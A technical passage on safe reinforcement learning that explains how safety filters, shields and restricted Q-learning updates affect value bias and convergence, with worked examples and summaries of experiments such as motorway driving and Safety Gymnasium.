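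Exact maximisation also favours actions whose values the Q-function overestimates. For the hopping robot with its full action range, Ryu and colleagues report a mean final return of 460 with exact maximisation and 428 with gradient ascent. For a simulated humanoid, the mean was 460 with exact maximisation and 623 with gradient ascent. They suspect that the network was too small to represent the humanoid's Q-function, so finding the network's true maximum hindered learning. Returns varied widely between runs, and the two methods also used different learning targets. The experiments constrained actions only by narrowing their range and did not test safe sets that change with the state.

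Another way to reduce the computation is to choose a Q-function that is easy to maximise. If it is concave in the action and the safe set is convex, every local maximum is a global one. A quadratic Q-function is the simplest example, but it may fit the true values badly. In the same hopping task, a method of this type reached a mean return of only 246.

The exact method is practical in some applications. *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2023) applies it to a small power system with three generators, solar panels and a battery. Supply must exactly equal demand each hour, and the connection to the main grid can carry only 30 kilowatts. The algorithm trains a Q-network with a penalty for imbalance. After training, it converts the network into a mixed-integer program, adds the power balance and the generators' ramping limits as hard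 constraints, and finds the action with the highest Q-value that satisfies them.

Over 30 test days, this schedule always balanced supply and demand and cost 13.7% more than the best schedule computed with a perfect forecast. Three standard deep reinforcement learning methods did not balance supply and demand, and had errors of 31.5% to 52.4%. The exact method needed 17 seconds of computation and the others needed 4.3 to 4.9 seconds, but the difference hardly matters when decisions are an hour apart.

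However, the standard methods had no filter in this test, so the test doesn't show how much better maximisation is than projection. Lemma 1 doesn't apply to the result, because the network learned its values with a penalty in place of the hard constraint. The schedule sometimes used an expensive generator when a cheaper one was available, which the paper attributes to errors in the estimated Q-function.

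### Weighting the projection by curvature

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but change how it measures distance. Their filter uses the Hessian of the Q-function, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the action, which describes how sharply the value bends in each direction. They evaluate it at the unrestricted optimum $u_{\text{ref}}$ and reverse its sign:

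$$W(s) = -\nabla_u^2 Q(s,u_{\text{ref}}), \qquad u_W = \arg\min_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} (u-u_{\text{ref}})^\top W(s)\,(u-u_{\text{ref}})$$

Near a peak, the Hessian is negative in every direction, so $W$ is positive. The filter then avoids moving the action in directions where the value falls quickly. If the safe set is convex, the problem stays convex and takes about as long to solve as ordinary projection. The weights don't affect safety, since the filter still chooses from the same set. Lin and Xu include an action in that set if it leads to a safe next state. Their proof that the system stays safe forever assumes that every safe state has such an action, which isn't always true, as the braking car example shows.

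In the heater example, the Q-value is a constant minus $d^\top H d$, so its Hessian is $-2H$ and $W = 2H$. The factor of 2 doesn't change which action is best, and we can use $H$ itself. For a single linear constraint $a^\top u \le b$ that the proposal violates, the solution is

$$u_W = u_{\text{ref}} - \frac{a^\top u_{\text{ref}} - b}{a^\top H^{-1} a}\, H^{-1} a$$

Here $a = (1,0)$ and $b = 1$, so the proposal exceeds the limit by 1. The vector $H^{-1}a$ is about (2.78, −2.22), and $a^\top H^{-1}a$ is about 2.78. Dividing the vector by this number gives a correction of (1, −0.8), and subtracting the correction from (2, 0) gives (1, 0.8), the best safe action. Ordinary projection uses the identity matrix in place of $H$, so it moves the action straight towards the boundary.

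Lin and Xu prove that the weighted projection always finds the best safe action if the Q-function is exactly quadratic and strictly concave. For other Q-functions, they bound the loss under two assumptions. The first is that the Hessian changes by at most $L_2$ per unit of distance between actions. The second is that the Q-function curves downwards by at least $\mu^2$ in every direction throughout a region around $u_{\text{ref}}$. This region has radius $D$ in the weighted distance and contains the weighted projection, the ordinary projection $u_I$ and the best safe action $u^*$. The bound is

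$$Q(s,u^*) - Q(s,u_W) \ \le\ \frac{L_2 D^3}{3\mu^3}$$

Lin and Xu derive this by expanding the Q-function around its peak. The linear term vanishes, and no safe action has a smaller quadratic loss than $u_W$. Only the higher-order remainders can make $u^*$ better than $u_W$. Each remainder is at most $L_2/6$ times the cube of the action's distance from the peak, and that distance is at most $D/\mu$. The argument fails if $u_{\text{ref}}$ is at a physical limit, such as full throttle, because the slope of the Q-function need not be zero there.

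The weighted projection is at least as good as the ordinary one if its advantage in the quadratic approximation outweighs the same error term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta^2 - 1)\,\delta^2 \ \ge\ \frac{L_2 D^3}{3\mu^3}$$

where $\delta$ is the weighted distance from $u_{\text{ref}}$ to $u_W$, and $\beta$ is how many times farther away $u_I$ is in that measure. In the heater example, the left-hand side is 0.64, the difference between the two losses. The smallest curvature is $\mu^2 = 0.4$ and the region needs a radius of about 1.41. If we now add a small non-quadratic term to the Q-function and the minimum curvature stays near 0.4, the condition holds as long as $L_2$ is at most about 0.17. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the weighted projection may also win with a larger $L_2$.

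### Learning the weights

In practice, the agent has to estimate the Hessian from data. Lin and Xu represent the Q-function as a sum of features, including a block that is quadratic in the action, and fit it offline by repeatedly computing learning targets and running a regression. The regression includes one penalty that encourages strong downward curvature and another that discourages rapid changes in curvature. These penalties bring the learned Q-function closer to satisfying the two assumptions, but the guarantees require the true Q-function to satisfy them, and the penalties don't affect the true Q-function.

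If the learned matrix differs from the correct one by at most $\rho$, with $\rho < \mu^2$, the bound on the loss grows by $G\sqrt{2\rho}\,D/\mu^2$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the Q-function in the region. The factor $\sqrt{2\rho}\,D/\mu^2$ limits how far the error can move the action. For the heaters, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.5, but the actual shift would be less than 0.01, so this bound can be very loose.

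Lin and Xu tested both projections on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path around spherical obstacles. Its state had 13 components, and its action was the thrust of four rotors, updated every 0.1 seconds. A predictive controller with a 20-step horizon proposed the actions. Lin and Xu report that both projections avoided the obstacles and took similar time to compute, but the weighted one followed the path more closely near the obstacles and preserved more value. They show these results as plots and give no averages, so it is hard to judge how large or consistent the improvement was. The safety constraints included a slack variable that allows violations, so the simulation did not test a hard filter.

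The data for the Hessian came from the predictive controller's own trajectories. An agent trained behind a hard filter has no data on unsafe actions, but the Hessian has to be accurate at $u_{\text{ref}}$, which is unsafe whenever the filter needs to intervene.

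## How can the Q-learning update be restricted to safe actions?

The restricted update requires no data on unsafe actions, because the agent never uses their values to choose an action or compute a learning target.

### The algorithm

With a table of Q-values and a filter $\phi$, the agent repeats five steps:

1. Propose an action $a$ in the current state $s$. This is usually the safe action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
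2. Filter the proposal. The filter returns $u = \phi(s,a)$, which equals $a$ if $a$ is safe.
3. Execute $u$, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Record the transition as $(s,u,r,s')$, with the executed action in place of the proposed one.
5. Find the safe action set of $s'$ and update one entry:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \alpha \Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',b) - Q(s,u) \,\Big]$$

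If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is $r$. After training, the agent picks the safe action with the highest Q-value in each state. By Lemma 1, this greedy policy is the best safe policy once the Q-values of the safe actions are correct.

The set in step 5 should contain exactly the actions that the filter lets through in $s'$. If it also includes actions that the filter blocks because it cannot verify them, the agent never executes those actions, so their entries keep their initial values and can bias the targets just as unsafe entries do. If the set is too small, the target may miss the best available action and be too low.

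Some filters can't list the safe actions and can only test whether a given action is safe. If the actions are discrete, the software can sort them by their Q-values in $s'$ and test them in order, starting with the highest. The Q-value of the first action that passes is the maximum over the safe actions.

### Why the table converges

Controlled invariance guarantees that step 5 always has an action to choose from. Let $\Omega$ be the controlled-invariant set that the filter protects. A safe action can lead only to states in $\Omega$. Every state in $\Omega$ has at least one safe action, because some policy keeps the system in $\Omega$ forever, and the action it takes there must be safe. An agent that starts in $\Omega$ therefore never has to maximise over an empty set.

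We can now define the restricted Bellman operator $T$, which turns one table into another. For each state $s$ in $\Omega$ and each safe action $u$ in that state,

$$(TQ)(s,u) = r(s,u) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,u) \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',b)$$

Tsitsiklis's contraction argument carries over to $T$. Take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them over all safe state-action pairs. In a next state $s'$, let $b_1$ be the safe action with the highest value in $Q_1$. The maximum of $Q_2$ is at least $Q_2(s',b_1)$, so

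$$\max_b Q_1(s',b) - \max_b Q_2(s',b) \ \le\ Q_1(s',b_1) - Q_2(s',b_1) \ \le\ D$$

where both maxima run over the safe actions. Swapping the tables gives the same limit in the other direction. The rewards cancel when we subtract $TQ_2$ from $TQ_1$, and averaging over next states can't increase the difference. This leaves

$$\big| (TQ_1)(s,u) - (TQ_2)(s,u) \big| \ \le\ \gamma D$$

for every safe pair, which makes $T$ a contraction in the maximum norm. If two tables differ by at most 7 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, ten applications bring them within 2.5 of each other and fifty bring them within 0.04. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one table satisfies $Q = TQ$. That table is $Q_{\text{safe}}$, since $T$ is the right-hand side of its Bellman equation.

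The step-size conditions control the sampling noise as before, so the restricted update converges with probability 1 by Tsitsiklis's theorem. Convergence also follows because deleting the unsafe actions and all states outside $\Omega$ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and the restricted update is ordinary Q-learning in that process.

The agent still has to try every safe action infinitely often in every state of $\Omega$, but no unsafe ones. A constant rate of exploration is enough. For example, if there are ten actions, the agent proposes a random one a tenth of the time, and the filter passes safe actions unchanged, then the agent tries each safe action on at least 1% of its visits to a state.

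A safe action that the agent never tries can bias the values. If state B in the earlier example had a second safe action with an initial value of 8, and the agent never tried it, the value of left would converge to 7.2 even with the restricted maximum. States that the agent never visits do not necessarily bias the values. For example, a filter can divide $\Omega$ into regions that no safe path connects. An agent that always starts in one region learns nothing about the others, but its targets never use values from them.

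The proof applies the same operator $T$ throughout, so each state's set of safe actions must stay fixed. If the set changes, so does the table that the agent should converge to (a later section covers filters that change during learning). The set must also depend only on the state. Some safety rules depend on past events, such as a rule in a submarine game that the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules by adding to each state the current state of a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks the relevant past events. The automaton for the diver rule has 31 states, so a table would need up to 31 times as many entries.

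### Why one-step Q-learning needs no importance weights

A filter changes how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the agent in the braking example proposes each of the eleven rates 0, 0.5, 1, ..., 5 with equal probability. Projection changes the six lowest proposals to 2.85, so the car brakes at 2.85 with probability 6/11 and at each of the other five safe rates with probability 1/11.

Methods that learn about one policy from another policy's data often correct for such differences by multiplying each sample by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second. One-step Q-learning doesn't need these weights, because its target doesn't depend on why the agent took an action or on what it does next. In the braking example, the entry for 2.85 gets six times as many updates as the entry for 3, but both converge to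 the correct values.

Targets that span several steps do need a correction. A two-step target is $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 \max_b Q(s_{t+2},b)$, and the second reward depends on the second action. Suppose B has a second safe action worth 3, and the agent chooses evenly between it and slow, which is worth 1. Two-step targets for left then average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the correct value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Importance sampling weights the samples with slow by 0 and the others by 2, which raises the average to 2.7. Computing these weights requires the probability that each action is executed after filtering, including when the filter substitutes it for another action.

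### SARSA with safe actions

Gros and colleagues note that SARSA needs no restriction if the agent chooses only safe actions, because the next action $a'$ in its target is then safe. If a separate filter makes the actions safe, the programmer has to use the executed action as $a'$. Suppose that the agent goes left and proposes fast in B, but the filter replaces it with slow. If the target for left uses the executed action, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it uses the proposed action, and fast has an initial value of 8, it is 7.2. That error never disappears because the agent never updates the value of fast.

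SARSA is easier to use in practice than the restricted maximum because it needs only the action that the filter executes in $s'$, not a list of the safe actions there. But, as in the unfiltered case, it reaches the optimal values (here $Q_{\text{safe}}$) only if the agent keeps exploring while its choices become greedy.

### Deep Constrained Q-learning

In 2020, Kalweit and colleagues applied the restricted update to deep Q-networks and tested it on motorway driving. In their counterexample, described earlier, the restricted maximum excludes the unsafe option at the fork, so the fork's value is 1 instead of 3. Later updates carry this value back to the earlier decision, and the agent then takes the turn that leads to a return of 2.

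Kalweit and colleagues then added more branches that offered higher returns but passed through unsafe states. They compared the restricted update with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The restricted update needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy when there was one such branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. Most of this reduction comes from the restricted learner knowing the safe sets from the start, whereas the other learner had to discover each unsafe state by entering it.

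The driving agent chose between staying in its lane, moving left and moving right. A separate controller in the traffic simulator SUMO handled acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. The reward was 1 at the desired speed and fell in proportion to the deviation, so driving a quarter too slowly gave 0.75. The agent had to obey three kinds of constraint:

- Lane changes had to be safe according to a planner that predicted the surrounding traffic, and the car could not leave the road.
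- The car had to move right if it had at least 10 seconds of free road in both its own lane and the lane to the right.
- The car could change lanes at most twice in 10 seconds.

Staying in lane always counted as safe, and safety took priority if the constraints conflicted, so the agent always had an action available.

All agents trained for 2.5 million gradient steps on the same 500,000 transitions, collected by a random policy. One baseline applied the constraints only when choosing actions after training. Another subtracted penalties from the reward when the agent changed lanes or was not in the right-hand lane. The last added penalties for constraint violations to the network's training loss. For each of the two penalty methods, Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random settings of the penalty weights and kept the one that produced the fewest violations among agents that changed lanes at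 all.

The experiments tested the agents with 20 to 80 vehicles on the road and averaged the results over ten training runs. Only the agent with the restricted update satisfied every constraint at every step. It also drove fast and varied least between runs. The agent with constraints added after training never changed lanes. The penalty-based agents either drove fast with many violations or drove slowly with few. The paper gives these results mostly as plots, so the exact differences are hard to state.

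Another agent learned from about 20,000 transitions in HighD, a set of recordings of real traffic on German motorways. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the agent trained on simulated data, but their performance differed with 50 or more. The one-step target made the recordings usable because it doesn't need importance weights, which would have required the unknown probability that each recorded driver would change lanes.

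These experiments test the restricted target and the masked choice of action, but not learning behind a live filter, because the agents learned from fixed datasets.

### Constraints over several steps

The limit on lane changes depends on what the agent will do over the next 10 seconds, so a planner can't check it for one action alone. Kalweit and colleagues estimate the number of future lane changes with a second set of values, $J_h(s,a)$, for horizons of $h = 1$ to 5 steps of 2 seconds each. If $j$ is 1 when the car changes lanes and 0 otherwise, the learning targets are

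$$J_1:\ \ j, \qquad\qquad J_h:\ \ j + J_{h-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for } h > 1$$

where $a'$ is the allowed action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. The agent may take an action only if $J_5(s,a) \le 2$. The horizon is finite, so the sum needs no discounting and the threshold keeps its plain meaning of two lane changes in 10 seconds. An alternative rule allowed optional lane changes only if they would raise the speed by more than 0.25 metres per second over the same period. It led to equivalent behaviour.

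This limit is weaker than a hard filter because $J_5$ is an expected value. A policy that changes lanes once half the time and three times the other half also averages two. The allowed set now depends on the agent's current policy, so it changes as the agent learns, and the convergence proof above doesn't apply.

Kalweit and colleagues prove a theorem for constraints that span several steps, but it covers policy iteration, which uses a known model and alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They show that no round makes the policy worse, and infer optimality from the standard theorem for policy iteration. That theorem assumes that the available actions don't depend on the current policy, but these constraints can break that assumption. Suppose the limit is one lane change, and the current policy will change lanes at the next step whatever happens. Changing lanes now would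 make two, so this round excludes it, even if changing now and then staying in lane would give the highest return. It is therefore doubtful that the method always finds the best policy under such constraints.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) reused the restricted update for imitation. The agent inferred a reward function from an expert that drove without a keep-right rule, then learned Q-values for that reward with the update restricted to actions the rule allows. It never broke the rule in the test scenarios and was only slightly slower than the expert. Masking prevents violations whatever the Q-values are, so the agent's speed is better evidence of their quality.

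Learning the values can take a lot of data even when the target is correct. In the same paper, a restricted deep Q-network trained on the true reward, with 50,000 samples and 100,000 iterations, did much worse than the imitating agent. The earlier driving experiments had used ten times as many samples and 25 times as many gradient steps.

Lim and colleagues replace the explicit safe set with a random behaviour policy that keeps the agent in safe states. They build the learning target from this policy and use regularisation to keep the final policy consistent with it. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must be random enough to explore the safe region.

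Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence for a closely related update, which Kalweit and colleagues had left largely to future work. Their shield allows an action if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state afterwards is below a threshold, assuming the best possible backup behaviour. The operator keeps the maximum over all actions but sets the value of every blocked action to zero:

$$(BQ)(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{b \in A} Q(s',b) \,\big] & \text{if the shield allows } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

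They show that this is also a contraction in the maximum norm, and that the table converges even while the agent is still learning which actions are safe. Whenever the shield rejects a proposed action, the agent updates that action's entry towards zero, then executes a backup action and updates the backup action's entry too. An initial value of 8 for a blocked action therefore shrinks towards zero, whereas the restricted update leaves it in the table and ignores it.

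This works only if rewards aren't negative. If slow has a reward of −10, a value of zero for fast raises the estimate for left from −9 to 0, the same bias as before. In one of the four environments in which Goodall and Belardinelli compare their method with another shield, the mean return was −21.4, so at least some rewards must have been negative. The theorem doesn't cover that case unless the software shifts the rewards first. Restricting the maximum itself to safe actions works for rewards of either sign.

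In the tabular environments tested, the method reached the required probability of safety in almost all cases, usually with higher returns than the alternatives. Its closest competitor, Recovery RL, used a different safe set and a different learning target, so the comparison doesn't show how much the target contributed.

### Maximising over continuous actions

With continuous actions, the agent has to solve an optimisation problem for every learning target as well as for every action it takes. Ryu and colleagues' exact method took a median of 84 milliseconds per problem for the hopping robot. At that speed, computing the targets for a batch of 64 transitions would take about 5.4 seconds, and training may need millions of batches.

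Approximate searches are much faster, but they can miss the maximum. Suppose the search always finds a safe action whose Q-value is within $\delta$ of the best. Each target is then too low by at most $\gamma\delta$. The errors build up as values pass from state to state, and if $e$ is the largest error in the final values, then $e \le \gamma(e + \delta)$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$e \ \le\ \frac{\gamma \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

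With $\gamma = 0.9$, a search error of 0.1 can lower the values by up to 0.9. The search must also stay inside the safe set, because even one step outside it can bring back the overestimated values of unsafe actions.

Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, simplify the problem by choosing a Q-function that contains the safety constraints. MPC stands for model predictive control, a planning method that some safety filters also use. *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC* (2019) explains the underlying idea, which is to treat the settings of an MPC controller as the adjustable parameters of a Q-function, like the weights of a neural network.

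In terms of rewards, the Q-value of an action is the value of the best plan that starts with it:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \max_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k r_\theta(x_k,u_k) + \gamma^N v_\theta(x_N)$$

The plan must start at $x_0 = s$ with $u_0 = a$, follow a linear model $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + b$, satisfy the safety constraints at each step, and end in a safe terminal region. The functions $r_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ are concave and quadratic, so a solver can find the best plan quickly.

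If we remove the condition $u_0 = a$, the solver also chooses the first action. The same program then returns the highest Q-value over all safe actions and the action that achieves it. If no safe plan starts with an action, that action has no Q-value, so we don't have to specify the safe set separately.

Suppose a cart at position 0 should approach position 3 but must not pass position 1. An action $a$ moves the cart by $a$ and has a reward of $-a^2$. The plan is one step long and has a final value of $-(x_1 - 3)^2$, where $x_1$ is the cart's new position. Without discounting, the Q-value is $-a^2 - (a-3)^2$. Moving by 0.5 has a Q-value of −6.5. Moving by 1.5 would give the highest value, −4.5, but it has no Q-value because it breaks the limit. If the first action isn't fixed in advance, the solver returns $a = 1$, with a value of −5.

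"Robust" in the title refers to errors in the model. Zanon and Gros treat every difference between prediction and reality as a disturbance from a bounded set, and tighten the constraints by the worst error that such disturbances can cause. If a disturbance could move the cart by up to 0.2, the plan may go no further than 0.8, and the best value falls to −5.48. A simple feedback controller can keep the system in the terminal region under any of these disturbances. If a safe plan exists at the start, these conditions guarantee that one exists at every later step, which is the same property that controlled invariance gives the table.

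To learn, the agent solves the program once with the recorded action fixed, which gives $Q_\theta(s,a)$, and once in the next state with the action free, which gives the maximum in the learning target. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and the target. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ can be obtained from the solver's output with little extra computation. To explore, the agent adds a random term to the planning objective, such as a penalty for the distance between the first action and a randomly chosen one. The constraints still apply, so exploratory actions are as safe as any others.

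The guarantee that a safe plan exists assumes fixed parameters $\theta$, so an update to $\theta$ could leave the current state without one. Zanon and Gros suggest accepting an update only if a safe plan still exists, taking a smaller step, or requiring in the learning problem that a safe plan exist. They had no such failures in their simulations. A disturbance outside the assumed set is harder to deal with, because no finite amount of data can show that the set contains every future disturbance. When such a disturbance occurs, the software enlarges the set. It also softens the constraints so that the optimization problem still has a solution, but the system may be unsafe for a short time.

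A linear model also makes the controller more cautious than necessary, since any nonlinearity counts as a disturbance. A quadratic program with few parameters usually can't represent $Q_{\text{safe}}$ exactly. Q-learning then finds the parameters that best fit the values, and these may not earn the highest return. Zanon and Gros therefore consider policy-gradient methods an attractive alternative, although safety constraints can bias the gradient estimates too.

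## Does treating the filter as part of the environment remove the bias?

The restricted update requires a list of the safe actions in the next state, which some filters can't provide. The programmer can instead record the actions the agent proposes and leave Q-learning unchanged, which treats the filter as part of the environment. With a table of values, this removes the bias as long as the filter's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action. Several groups have proved versions of this result under different assumptions about the filter.

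### Shields that list actions and shields that correct them

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield by solving a two-player game. The environment picks the next observation from those that a coarse model allows. The other player picks the action and wins if the system never breaks the safety specification. The shield allows an action only if that player can still win from the resulting state, whatever the environment does.

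A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to masking. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

With a post-posed shield, the agent updates the executed action with the observed reward. It can also update the rejected action, with either the same reward or a fixed penalty. In the earlier example, suppose the entry for going fast in B starts at 8. The agent proposes fast, the shield executes slow, and the reward is 1. If the rejected action gets the same reward, both entries move towards 1. The entry for fast no longer stays at 8, so this second update removes the bias that arose when the software recorded only executed actions. The update for slow is also valid, so the agent gets two correct updates from one step.

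Punishment is riskier because it can raise an action's estimate above its true value. Suppose slow has a reward of −10, going right in A has a reward of −5, and the punishment is −1. The entry for fast converges to −1, which raises the estimate for left to −0.9 when its true value is −9, so the agent goes left when it should go right. Subtracting a penalty from the observed reward avoids this problem, as shown earlier.

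The agent can also submit a ranked list of proposals. The shield executes the first safe one, or chooses an action itself if none is safe. A list of three unsafe actions therefore yields four updates from one step.

To show that learning converges, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the shield and the environment into one Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. For post-posed shields, they also require that if the agent proposes no safe action, the shield draws the replacement from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time.

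The experiments tested shields with tabular Q-learning in two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In the grid with the opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or that received penalties, settled on a longer one. These results don't contradict the convergence argument, because it assumes unlimited training and the experiments stopped after a finite amount. The experiments measured rewards, not errors in the Q-values.

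### Shields with a memory

Another of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and while a valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. It must also record when the valve last changed. If the agent proposes closing the valve one second after it opened, the shield keeps it open, but it allows the same action five seconds after the valve opened.

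An agent that sees only the water level can't tell these situations apart. Suppose closing the valve is worth 10, keeping it open is worth 4, and the agent has a single table entry for proposing to close it at this level. The entry averages 5.2 if the valve opened too recently in 80% of the cases, and 8.8 if it did in 20%. Neither average is correct for either situation, and the average changes whenever the agent changes how it explores. The Markov property fails because the outcome depends on more than the visible state and the proposal.

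Adding the shield's internal state to the agent's state fixes this problem. The table then has separate entries for a valve that can close and one that must stay open, and each entry has a fixed distribution of outcomes. This makes the table larger. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield for this one tank from a game with 602 states.

The agent doesn't need to see the shield's internal state if the specification only restricts the current situation, such as "the level never falls below 1 litre", and the latest observation determines the state of the coarse model. In that case the visible state already contains everything the shield uses. When the agent does need the shield's state, a programmer who leaves it out won't be alerted by safety violations, because the shield keeps the system safe either way.

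### Keeping an algorithm's guarantees

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) puts the safety check in a wrapper around the environment. The agent learns from camera-like images, while a separate object detector finds the positions of obstacles and passes them to the formally verified safety check. If the check rejects an action, the wrapper executes a safe action chosen uniformly at random.

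Their second theorem states that an algorithm which would converge to the best policy in the original environment converges to the best safe policy in the wrapped one. The proof compares policies in the two environments. A policy that proposes only safe actions behaves identically in both, because the wrapper never intervenes. A policy $\pi'$ that sometimes proposes unsafe actions behaves in the wrapped environment exactly as the following safe policy does in the original:

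$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi'(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{|A_{\text{safe}}(s)|} \sum_{b \notin A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi'(b \mid s), \qquad a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

This formula divides the probability of unsafe proposals equally among the safe actions. If an agent proposes an unsafe action half the time and each of two safe actions a quarter of the time, the wrapper executes each safe action half the time. The returns possible in the wrapped environment are therefore exactly those that safe policies can earn in the original environment, and the best policy in the wrapped environment is the best safe policy.

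The theorem, as worded, assumes only that the algorithm converges in the original environment. The guarantee must also cover the wrapped environment, since an algorithm could converge in one and fail to converge in the other. Tabular Q-learning meets this requirement because the standard convergence theorem applies to every finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards.

Hunt and colleagues chose random replacements because the more variable outcomes should teach the agent to avoid proposing unsafe actions. A fixed replacement gives the agent no reason to avoid them.

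They tested the wrapper in four simulated environments with PPO. It prevented every unsafe action, while unfiltered PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 of them, depending on the environment. In an adaptive cruise control task, the median final reward was 967 with the wrapper and 529 without it. In the other three tasks, the rewards were equal or nearly equal. These results support the claim that the wrapper needn't reduce performance, but they aren't evidence about bias in Q-learning, because PPO doesn't learn Q-values.

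### The theorem for perfect filters

Oh and colleagues prove the result for any perfect filter, whether it projects unsafe actions, replaces them with a fallback or uses some other fixed rule. They work in the filtered MDP, whose state space is $\Omega^*$, the largest set in which the system can stay safe forever. Their theorem has three parts.

Every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, and every action that the filter returns keeps the system there. By induction, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever actions the learning algorithm proposes.

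The filtered MDP has fixed transition probabilities, fixed bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, so any algorithm that converges on all such MDPs also converges on this one. The algorithm learns from the state, the proposed action, the reward and the next state. Its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still apply.

**Optimality.** If the learned policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered MDP, then running the policy through the same filter earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe policy can earn. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the only return lost is what the safety requirement rules out.

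The proof of optimality uses the property that made the safe and filtered values agree earlier: a perfect filter maps the full set of actions exactly onto the safe set. For any bounded value function $V$ and any state in $\Omega^*$, this gives

$$\sup_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \sup_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,u\big] \Big\}$$

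The supremum equals the maximum whenever a best action exists. The left-hand side comes from the Bellman equation of the filtered MDP, and the right-hand side comes from the Bellman equation of the original problem restricted to safe actions.

The two Bellman equations are therefore the same, and by the contraction argument they have a single bounded solution. The learned policy's return in the filtered MDP is by definition the return of the actions the filter executes, so a nearly optimal policy in the filtered MDP, when run through the filter, gives a nearly optimal safe policy in the other problem.

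### What each assumption does

The theorem needs several assumptions, and leaving one out can affect safety, convergence or the return:

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| $\Omega^*$ contains at least one state | There is no safe policy to learn |
| Every episode starts in $\Omega^*$ | No policy can guarantee safety from the starting state, and the filter may have no safe action to return |
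| Transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed | The correct values change over time, so the table has no fixed limit |
| Rewards are bounded | Values may be infinite, and the contraction argument for bounded functions no longer applies |
| The filter returns only safe actions | The system can fail during training or later |
| The filter never changes a safe action | Some safe actions may become impossible to execute, including the best one |
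| The filter uses the largest possible safe set | The agent may miss a better safe policy that the filter forbids |
| The filter stays the same over time | The same proposal has different outcomes at different times |
| Step sizes and exploration meet the algorithm's own conditions | The values may not converge, or may converge to the wrong numbers |

For continuous states and actions, the theorem also requires technical conditions that make the expectations well defined. A finite table meets them automatically.

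Two of these assumptions can be replaced by the weaker requirement that every safe action is the result of some proposal. For example, a filter that swaps two safe actions breaks the rule against changing safe actions, but the agent can still execute either one by proposing the other, so the two Bellman equations still have the same solution.

The filter's replacements may also vary over time, as long as the set of safe actions stays fixed and the filter leaves those actions unchanged. Replacements can vary with ranked proposals, for example, where the replacement for a rejected action depends on the agent's second choice. Assume that the agent keeps updating every entry, and let $E$ be the largest amount by which any entry is too high in the long run. We measure a safe entry against its correct value and an unsafe entry against the value of the best safe action in the same state. Each update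 uses the outcome of a safe action, so each target is too high by at most $\gamma E$, apart from random error that averages out. This gives $E \le \gamma E$, so $E$ must be zero. Safe entries can't stay too low either, since the maximum in each target is at least as large as the best safe entry. The safe entries therefore converge to the correct values, even though the unsafe ones may keep moving.

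### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In Goal, a small car with two driven wheels had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, the same car had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the wall. The agents trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds for each method.

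The filtered agents used soft actor-critic (SAC) and trained behind one of two filters:

- The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the system could remain safe, and switched to a learned fallback controller when the estimate was too low.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller. It accepted the proposal only if the simulated car almost came to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

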